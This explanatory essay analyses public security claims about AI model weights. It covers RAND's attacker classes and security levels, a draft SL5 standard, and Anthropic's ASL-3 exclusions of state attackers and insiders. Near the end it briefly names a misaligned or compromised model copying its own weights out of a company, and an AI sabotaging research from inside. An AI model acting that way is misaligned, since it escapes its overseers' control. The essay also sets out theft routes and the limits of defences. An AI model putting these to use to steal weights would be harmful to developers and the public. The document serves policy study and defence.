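# Model-weight security claims that exclude state attackers, and what the exclusion reveals

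## Model weights and the parts of a security claim

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they encode what the model can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission, so developers of the most capable models publish statements about how well they guard the weights. Some developers add that their protection will probably not stop the intelligence services of leading states, at least when those services use their best people and tools.

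Suppose a developer writes that it guards its model weights well, but not against the best state attackers. This tells a legislator something she may need to judge the company, but a foreign intelligence officer can read it too. Because the sentence can mean several different things, it is unclear what either reader has learned, or which of them the developer should have told.

### What a thief gets

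Weights are worth stealing because they hold the whole result of a very expensive training process. In a study of how to secure them, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Producing equivalent weights from scratch takes computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how. According to RAND, a thief who has the file needs only the architecture (the layout of the network into which the weights fit) and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and running the model costs an estimated less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

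After a theft, the developer also can't see how people use the stolen copy. Ordinary customers never hold the weights, but send text to the developer's servers and get text back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model this way can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

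A thief who has a model's weights can bypass its safeguards. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs that run beside the model, so the thief does not have to run them. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are part of the stolen file, but fine-tuning, which is additional training on a chosen set of examples, can undo them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse built-in protections. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that no model's safeguards survive enough fine-tuning.

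That evidence comes from models whose developers released them on purpose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the successor to the 2025 report, expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, potentially with none of the mitigations. This seems right, because a developer who plans an open release can filter dangerous material out of the training data and try retraining the model for harm before release, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. A developer who never meant to release the weights has less reason to do either, and may rely on filters that run on its own servers and wouldn't be stolen with the weights.

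Developers also cannot recall a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. Theft leaves a developer in a worse position, because it may not know that the copy exists. Developers can embed a fingerprint in a model, a signal that lets them trace derivatives back to their source. But such signals are harder to sustain once other people control the weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and tracing a copy does not stop it from running.

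It is hard to establish how often thieves succeed. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, presumably because they do not count leaks as thefts. The lack of documented thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of never became public.

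All this concerns closed models. If anyone can download a model's weights, there is no point in guarding a copy, and RAND leaves such models out of its study for that reason. If a developer plans to release a model openly, secrecy matters only until the release. Even a closed model may have only a short lead over open ones. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

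### The parts of a claim

A security claim is a statement that named protections will probably stop named attackers from taking a named asset under stated conditions. Most of the vocabulary is older than today's AI models. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines a threat as an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset. Under the standard, the result of an evaluation has meaning only for the properties that the evaluators examined and the methods that they used, and the same applies to evaluations of weight security. The standard is only a partial guide to weight security because it excludes most controls on staff, buildings and procedures, and a developer's ability to protect its weights depends heavily on all three.

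A developer might claim, for example, "Until the end of June, our controls will probably stop a criminal group from copying the weights of Model A from the servers that answer customers' requests." This claim has an asset, an attacker, an environment, a degree of confidence and a period, and the developer can weaken it by changing any of these parts.

The asset is the weights of Model A. A promise to protect the weight file may not cover every way of getting at its contents. RAND also considers attackers who train their own model on the original's answers (distillation) and attackers who find another, less secure copy. The architecture is a separate asset and is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

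The Common Criteria describe attackers, or "threat agents", by their expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. Two readers of the phrase "a criminal group" may imagine very different combinations of these. RAND defines five classes of attacking operation to reduce that ambiguity.

The environment is the place and the circumstances in which the promise holds. In the invented claim, it is the public service. But the same weights are also kept on the training cluster, on machines where the developer's researchers use them, and perhaps in data centres that a partner runs. Each place has its own staff and weak points, and a thief needs to get into only one of them. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported in July 2025 that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for protection throughout a model's entire lifecycle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements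 About AI Development* (2025) suggests instead limiting the weights to the data centre where the model was trained and maybe a few others. A commercial developer can reduce the number of places only so far, because customers expect the model to be online all the time.

A security claim may rest partly on assumptions about the environment. Evaluators under the Common Criteria accept the stated assumptions about a product's environment as true and do not test them. One of the standard's own examples is that users will not write down their passwords. A developer that relies on its cloud provider to be honest and competent is making the same kind of assumption, and readers can assess it only if the developer states it in writing.

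The word "probably" states the confidence, and published policies can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promises to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", and gives it no credit on a criterion for quantitative thresholds. A number would help if the developer explained whether it was the chance of theft per attempt or over the whole period. RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and notes that the chance of at least one success is higher over many operations. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of $n$ attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.95^n$. That is 40 per cent for ten attempts and 64 per cent for twenty. Real attempts are not independent (an attacker learns from failure, and a defence that held once may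 hold again for the same reason), so the figures only illustrate how quickly a small chance per attempt can become a large one over a year.

A security claim needs to state the period it covers because attack methods change. Under *Scheme Note 22* (2020) from CSEC, the Swedish certification body for IT security, evaluators must search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days have passed between their assessment and the final report. By that standard, a claim about the security of weights goes out of date quickly. The word "eventually" in the policy above also refers to a period, but gives no date.

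Changing only the attacker in the invented claim changes what the claim implies about the developer. As it stands, with a criminal group, a reader can conclude that the developer keeps its software up to date and its passwords safe, and that a gang looking for quick money will probably get nothing. If the attacker is instead an employee who administers those servers, that person starts inside with a valid login, so the developer must have prevented even trusted staff from reading out the full weights. If the attacker is a leading state's top-priority operation, the claim has to cover planted job candidates, bribery, tampering at hardware suppliers and software flaws that nobody else has found. A competently run company might truthfully make the claim about criminals today, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, citing RAND's work, that security against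 the most capable states could take many years to build.

### Four meanings of an exclusion

A developer can also define the attacker by listing who the claim does not cover. Such an exclusion is sometimes an admission that these attackers would get in, but the same wording could describe four different situations.

At minimum, excluding an attacker from a security claim means that the developer doesn't say whether its defences would stop that attacker. The developer may still be working hard on those defences. A company halfway through building defences against state attackers, for example, should exclude them from its claim until the work is done.

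A developer may, however, know that the attacker can succeed, because its testers got in while simulating that attacker or its engineers identified a possible attack through analysis. The Common Criteria use the term "residual vulnerability" for a weakness that the expected attackers cannot exploit in the product's actual environment but a stronger attacker could. The term applies when someone has examined a particular weakness and judged that the attackers covered by the claim cannot exploit it.

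A report may also have no entries for very strong attackers because nobody looked for weaknesses that only they could exploit. CSEC does not expect evaluators to test beyond the attacker strength that the evaluation assumes. The levels of strength, from lowest to highest, are Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. Evaluators who test a product against a Basic attacker need to report only the leftover weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could use. CSEC reasons that evaluators will typically not recognise weaknesses that only a very strong attacker could exploit. The lack of entries is therefore no evidence either way about whether the product would withstand such attackers.

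Finally, the developer may have decided that stopping the attacker is somebody else's job. American nuclear plants are a clear example. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an applicant for a licence does not have to provide design features specifically to protect against attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The rule limits what the owner must pay for and presumably leaves the rest to the armed forces. It is not a finding that a plant would succumb to such an attack. One can make a similar case for AI developers, because they face state threats that, as *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues, no company can address alone. But a regulator set the limit for nuclear plants, whereas an AI developer that leaves state attackers to the government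 may have made that decision itself, and the government may not have accepted the job.

These situations can occur together or separately. A developer can try hard to stop an attacker without ever having tested its defences against that attacker, or it can know of a hole and be closing it. An admission, meaning a published statement that current protections are not expected to stop certain attackers, is more informative than silence because it gives the developer's forecast, but less informative than a demonstrated break-in. Readers should ask for a test if the defence is untested, and for a repair if there is a known hole. If the developer considers the attacker the government's responsibility, a test or repair will settle little until someone in government agrees.

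### Who reads the sentence

The Common Criteria list the people with an interest in a security evaluation: the buyers who carry the risk, developers, technical working groups, evaluators, and others, including auditors and academics. The list does not include attackers, although they can also read published results.

The readers of a security claim about model weights include attackers, who want to know whether the target is within their reach and where to attack. Overseers, meaning regulators, legislators, auditors, researchers, customers and the public, want to know how much risk remains and whether the developer is keeping its promises. Rivals learn how much protection a competitor considers sufficient, which they can treat as a standard to match or as an excuse to spend no more. The developer's own staff need to learn from it what they are guarding against, because a researcher who thinks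 only of hackers will not be wary of a stranger with an unusually generous consulting offer. These groups overlap. An employee may be paid by a foreign intelligence service, and a government that sends spies may also regulate the company or buy from it.

RAND acknowledged in 2024 that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share outside the company, but that a purely internal process is a poor fit when a theft could hurt people far beyond it, so policymakers must be able to engage with developers on how they manage the risk. In a private briefing, a developer can choose its audience and answer questions. A public document must use one wording and one level of detail for all its readers, including regulators, competitors, new recruits and intelligence officers.

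## The RAND security levels and the attackers they are measured against

Such different readers can rely on the same public wording only if they agree on what it means. RAND's 2024 study provides a common scale with five classes of attacking operation (OC1 to OC5, for operational capacity) and five levels of defence (SL1 to SL5, for security level). Each level is meant to stop operations in the class with the same number. Later work, including a draft standard for the top level, uses the same terms. How much a reader can conclude from "SL3" or "not SL5" depends on where the levels came from.

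### How the levels came about

RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (the conclusion says 31), and their views shaped the scale. Fourteen, almost half, worked at frontier AI companies, the kind of company the scale measures, and eight of those fourteen worked in information security. Only six held national security posts in government, which probably give the closest view of top state operations. Another six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

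With the experts' help, the researchers sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill. They then listed 38 routes a thief could use to get at model weights. They included a route if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts reported cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.

The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions), physical entry, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The most extreme routes include an armed break-in and a military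 takeover. Strong defences in one category don't make up for a gap in another, because an attacker may need only one route to reach the weights.

The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND showed them draft scores, took corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the report calls each published score a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a true average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. If an expert called a route infeasible for a class of attacker but known cases showed otherwise, the researchers relied on the cases.

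A score estimates the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and it applies to the most capable attacker in the class. It does not estimate how the same attack would fare against a company that already has SL3 or SL4 defences.

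To turn scores into levels, RAND used a rule that places a countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. If a route scores 1 for lone professional hackers (OC2) and 2 for criminal syndicates (OC3), the countermeasure enters at SL3. The rule only informed the lists of measures, which RAND adjusted over several rounds with the experts to allow for how measures interact and for the need for backups when one fails. The lists are therefore expert judgement, and the study did not test them by attacking a company that had followed them.

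Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, which means they are likely infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for the more capable state operations. A company that plans only for OC3 has no reason to guard against these eight, and RAND suggests that many companies may not be considering them. A developer that excludes state attackers may therefore have no defence against some methods, as well as weaker defences against the familiar ones.

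### Five classes of attacking operation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from weights to research know-how and reprints the original definitions. Each compares an operation to a number of people with a given skill, time and budget.

| Class | Comparable to | Time and budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
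| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | Many individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
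| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and similar work | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
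| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The figures are rough ceilings, and each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it. The names are examples, and the definition overrides the name if they conflict. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the word "state" does not correspond to a single class. One intelligence service might send out a low-budget batch of phishing emails (OC2), spend a year on a particular company (OC4), and reserve its best people for another operation (OC5). A small state's service may never get beyond OC3.

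The budgets can also be misread. RAND warns against judging an attack by the full price of its tools, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. A state that already owns such a tool can reuse it, so each further operation costs much less. The $10 million in the definition of OC4 excludes infrastructure the state has already paid for.

The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even they run only a handful at OC5. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, though not necessarily all at OC4. A developer that excludes only OC5 therefore concedes the weights to a state that makes them one of its few top priorities. If it also excludes OC4, a leading state might get them with one of its hundred or more routine operations a year.

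OC3 combines attackers with little in common, such as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal syndicate. The study groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer that defends well against outside criminals but badly against its own staff has not reached SL3. A claim about "criminal groups" therefore covers only one of the two threats that an SL3 claim should cover.

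The analysis also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND notes that a developer will find it much harder to protect them if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it.

### What a level promises

RAND defines its five security levels by the attacks a system could thwart. An SL1 system "can likely thwart amateur attempts". SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks of moderate effort or with no particular target. SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

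Every definition is hedged. The SL5 definition uses "plausibly" instead of "likely", and it requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop "most" operations. RAND attaches no percentage to any of these words. A company could meet the definition of SL4 and still lose its weights to an OC4 operation.

Hedges such as "likely" matter more when attackers try repeatedly. A defence that stops 90 per cent of attempts, which most people would accept as "likely", would stop ten independent attempts in a row only about 35 per cent of the time ($0.9^{10}$), so at least one would get through about 65 per cent of the time. Keeping the total risk from ten attempts below 10 per cent would require a success rate of about 1 per cent or less per attempt.

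If the attempts are not independent, the chance that at least one succeeds can be much lower. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the defence has a hole that lets every attempt succeed, and that without such a hole every attempt fails. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then still 10 per cent. Real cases probably fall between 10 and 65 per cent, unless the attacker learns enough from each failure to push the chance above 65. A reader who wants to know the risk over a year therefore needs an estimate of how many serious attempts to expect, which the security level alone does not provide.

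### From SL3 to SL5

The levels are cumulative, so an SL5 system includes the protections of the four levels below it. The steps from SL3 upwards are the important ones for defending against state attackers.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Background checks; screening every six months for staff with access to weights | Reliability programme for staff with direct access; occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |
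| Copying | Staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard | Hardware caps the total output from the protected system | Several people must approve any data leaving the isolated network |
| Isolation | Few, centrally managed storage places on dedicated machines | Physically separate storage with a few controlled connections | Completely isolated network, except for production use |
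| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

SL3 is the first level with protections against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system. The main protection is to stop even trusted researchers from reading the weights directly. Instead, they can use approved functions that return only a model's answers, run their own code on a machine with a strict limit on output, or work in a sealed room with no network connection. The SL3 benchmark also allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights and requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code.

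A limit on output works because the weights are so large. SL4 puts the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only so much data, because a defender at this level can no longer trust software to enforce it. The study suggests letting out no more than perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year across all connections. A thief who used the whole allowance would then need twenty years for a full copy. But a compressed or partial copy might be good enough, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. If a developer set its limit by the stored size instead, a thief could take a copy a tenth of that size in two years.

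SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The SL4 benchmark includes a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of capable state attackers, compared with one at SL3. At SL4, the details of the weight security system also become sensitive information that the company must protect, so it has a security reason to publish less about them.

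The number of independent layers is the simplest summary of the difference. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. If each layer had a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, an attacker would get through two layers 1 per cent of the time and four layers 0.01 per cent of the time. Independence is difficult to achieve because one bribed administrator or compromised supplier may undo several layers at once. States also hold many zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about), which is why the number of layers rises so steeply.

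SL5 adds isolation that few companies would otherwise consider. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Software and hardware come from the developer or an extremely reliable source. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection. If engineers could fix a production outage only by plugging in an outside device, production stays down.

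In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It found no way to use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from the national security community. By that assessment, no developer could stop OC5 in 2024, so admitting this did not distinguish one developer from another. Admitting an inability to stop OC4 would have revealed more about the particular company, because RAND did not say that SL4 was out of reach.

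The experts agreed much less about the upper levels than about the lower ones. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make much of the expense of the higher levels unnecessary. Others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 unattainable. They also disagreed about particular measures. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or infeasible. Some thought output limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work.

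The later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which drew on 20 experts, found a similar pattern that may reflect the participants' backgrounds. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may have seen attacks that never became public, or they may be used to working where money matters less. Outsiders can't easily tell which, which is a reason to treat "SL4" and "SL5" as less settled terms than "SL2".

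Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and for algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, so a developer's claim to be at SL4 is incomplete unless it names the asset. An organisation might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. Insights are harder to guard because a researcher can give one away in conversation. A thief with the right computers and staff could use them to build new models.

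### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what building SL5 would involve. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026, two years after the first study, as a preliminary draft. Engineers and security strategists at the SL5 Task Force wrote it. The Task Force is a non-profit that began in March 2025 and has drawn on security staff from AI developers, data centre operators and government. The acknowledgements name senior security people at Anthropic and OpenAI, with the caveat that this does not imply endorsement.

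The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to build a shielded building or redesign a chip, so the draft covers only work that has to start years ahead. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

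The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world, although it may link several sites. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller sealed zones that hold the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only tested and cryptographically signed code. Hardware caps how fast data can leave, so copying the full weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. Anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might rule out training a model across several sites, and that the cap only works while models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

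The buildings would follow a suitable subset of the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They would have interlocking doors, shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code required them. At least two cleared people would have to be present at all times. Each link between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. The AI chips would block the host computer from reading their memory.

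Several parts of this depend on things that nobody can yet supply. Current AI chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and the threat models of commercial chips exclude physical attacks. A developer that buys such chips inherits its supplier's exclusion. Private background checks may not be able to find a state's agents without government help. The draft also requires developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, though reliable screening against a sophisticated attacker is an unsolved research problem. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether any long-distance link can be made safe against a leading state.

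The draft leaves much to later versions, including most of the ordinary controls that a high-security organisation needs and a detailed mapping to the US Defense Department's existing requirements. The exact output caps are also undecided. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its secure rooms, but it is still an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

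The draft is also narrower than the phrase "SL5 developer" suggests, because it is written mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its AI research and gets more value from running a model internally than from selling access to it. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a developer could not run an online service for customers from inside it. The 2024 study had already treated production use separately and called for more research on how to protect it. Even if the task force meets its target, a developer in 2029 might have SL5 protection for a model that only its own staff use and weaker protection for the model it sells.

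### Attackers who move between classes

The scores behind the levels describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. An attack route gets easier to use when someone turns a rare skill into a product. Penetration testing toolkits such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike let people with extremely limited expertise search a system for a wide range of known flaws. A $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a device.

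AI tools that look for software flaws and write the code to exploit them can reduce the number of skilled people an attack requires, even if nobody has packaged that attack into a ready-made tool. The RAND definitions describe operations partly by the number of people involved. An OC3 operation is comparable to ten professionals working for several months, and an OC4 operation to 100 people working for a year. If software can do most of the work of the other 90 people, a ten-person criminal group could approach OC4 in digital attacks without hiring anyone.

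AI tools should improve a group's capability most in attacks that depend on finding and exploiting flaws in code, and less in those that depend on physical access or state powers. The tools do not provide what an intelligence service has, such as legal cover, access to a country's telephone network, or an agent who took a job at a hardware supplier ten years ago. A group could therefore end up with OC4 skill in one category of attack and OC3 skill in the rest, which a single scale from 1 to 5 can't represent.

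Under the rule that assigned countermeasures to levels, a route that scored 1 for OC3 in 2024 has its countermeasure first appear at SL4. If new tools raise the score to 2, the countermeasure moves down to SL3, and a company that met the old SL3 benchmark falls short of the new one even though its defences haven't changed. Attack speed matters too, because the SL3 benchmark gives a company up to seven days to install critical security updates on production systems. An attacker who can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within a day has most of a week to use it.

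AI also adds a kind of insider not anticipated in the definition of OC3. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat, although they leave specific countermeasures to a later version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the more mundane problem that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files may show employees material they have no right to see.

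Defenders can use the same tools. SL4 requires staff who can discover important unknown flaws, and such people are scarce, so software that helps with the search could make the level easier to reach. But a defender has to find and repair flaws across a whole company, while an attacker needs only enough of them for one path to the weights. It isn't obvious which side gains more. Either way, a developer whose security claim covers criminal groups but excludes states should recheck it whenever the tools available to criminals improve.

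## What developers say their protections do not withstand

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has published a list of attackers that its weight protection is not meant to stop, and has since changed both the list and its reasons for it. In 2025 it argued that the excluded states and state-backed groups would gain little from its models. By August 2026, according to one summary of its latest Risk Report, it said that no leading developer could keep such attackers out. Between those dates it also rewrote its policy. It had expected to require itself to protect against states, but the new policy makes this a recommendation for the whole industry.

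### Who is inside the ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) based the protections a model needed on what the model could do. Less capable models needed AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which for security meant a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", wording close to RAND's for SL2. Models needed ASL-3 once they could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To meet the ASL-3 security requirement, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it specified which attackers it meant.

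| Kind of attacker | Inside the standard | Outside the standard |
|---|---|---|
| States | Programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through novel attack chains or a compromised insider |
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks using zero-days |
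| Staff | Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

If a state's hackers scan thousands of companies for a known flaw and happen to find it at Anthropic, the ASL-3 standard covers them, so it does not exclude states entirely.

ASL-3 excludes most OC4 operations as well as a state's very best operations (OC5), because a year-long OC4 operation would almost certainly be targeted.

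One important case fits both columns. An intelligence service might send carefully researched phishing emails to Anthropic's engineers, using only well-known tools. Because the service is specifically targeting the company, it falls outside the standard. But Anthropic describes the techniques the standard covers as "not novel attack chains", which includes everything in this attack. Such cases are unlikely to be rare, since a state has good reason to save its secret methods for targets it can't reach with ordinary ones.

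The executive summary of the same Anthropic policy adds to the confusion because its test for ASL-3 is whether the company is highly protected against "non-state attackers". The full list also covers some state programmes and excludes about ten non-state groups, so a journalist or legislator who reads only the summary will get the scope slightly wrong.

The figure of ten is also likely to become outdated quickly. In 2025 Anthropic was already watching for models that could discover new chains of zero-days, and before releasing Mythos 5 in 2026 it judged that model to be a meaningful leap in offensive hacking. If such tools spread, many more groups will be able to build novel attacks without state funding. The standard, read literally, would still require protection against those groups, because Anthropic excluded only groups with state-level resources or backing. It would therefore become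 harder to meet without any change to its text.

### The reason for leaving states out

In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded the targeted state programmes and the ten or so groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". It did not cite untested defences, a known weakness or the government's responsibility as reasons.

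This is a claim about the model, not the defences. A model that helps a science graduate make a known weapon offers much less to a government that already employs weapons scientists. If that is right, stopping government spies would cost a great deal and prevent little of the harm the policy addresses.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the state keeps its copy to itself. An intelligence service that passed the weights to an armed group it sponsors, or lost them to another thief, would give the model to people for whom it makes a difference. Second, the argument considers only catastrophic harm, and a state might steal a model to help its own AI companies catch up. Anthropic can fairly reply that its policy was never meant to cover commercial loss, but the exclusion then offers no reassurance to readers worried about technological rivalry between states.

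The reason for excluding states would also stop applying once models became useful enough to them. Under version 2.2, a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state would cross a higher threshold, and Anthropic expected it to need ASL-4. The company had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved, but described its security standard as one that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". That standard was also the minimum for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development, for which Anthropic thought stronger security might be necessary.

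### The amendment of May 2025

The table's row for staff dates from 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 took effect. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as separate groups, so a sophisticated insider could fall outside the standard without working for a state.

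Anthropic classifies insiders as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access to systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An engineer who works with the weights every day and steals them is therefore a sophisticated insider, even if he has never hacked anything. A gifted hacker on the sales team without such access is a basic insider.

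After the amendment, the standard covered employees who would have to break into the systems that hold the weights, but not those who already had access. The main text of the policy still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and the exception is in a footnote. Anthropic described the change on its policy page as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, which it has kept in later versions of the policy, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It adds that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they don't change the level of risk much. The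 other capability that called for ASL-3 security was doing all the work of a junior AI researcher. There, Anthropic's main worry is an AI system that sabotages work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

The last of these reasons seems sound. The comparison with jailbreaks is less convincing, because it concerns only how likely each event is. Anthropic can retrain its filters after it discovers a jailbreak, but it can't recall stolen weights, and a single insider who posts them online gives everyone an unguarded model permanently. Theft can therefore account for much of the risk even if it is less likely. The small number of employees with access lowers the chance of a theft but doesn't limit the damage one would do.

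The amendment also separates ASL-3 from RAND's SL3, which readers could easily confuse because of the shared number. SL3 has to cover insiders who already have access, so a developer could meet ASL-3 in full without meeting the definition of SL3. (It is a further matter of dispute whether employees of the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models count as insiders.)

### From planned controls to controls in place

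In the same month as the amendment, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, without having established that the model needed the standard. In the announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, "primarily targeting threats from sophisticated non-state actors". Here "sophisticated" has its everyday meaning and does not refer to access.

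In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of the security it planned for ASL-3, and noted that many of the measures already existed. The outline included a rule that several people must approve access to the weights, software that lets only approved programs run on staff computers, sweeps of the offices for listening devices, and decoys such as fake model weights to catch intruders. By May 2025, the company reported that the approval rule and the restriction on programs were in effect.

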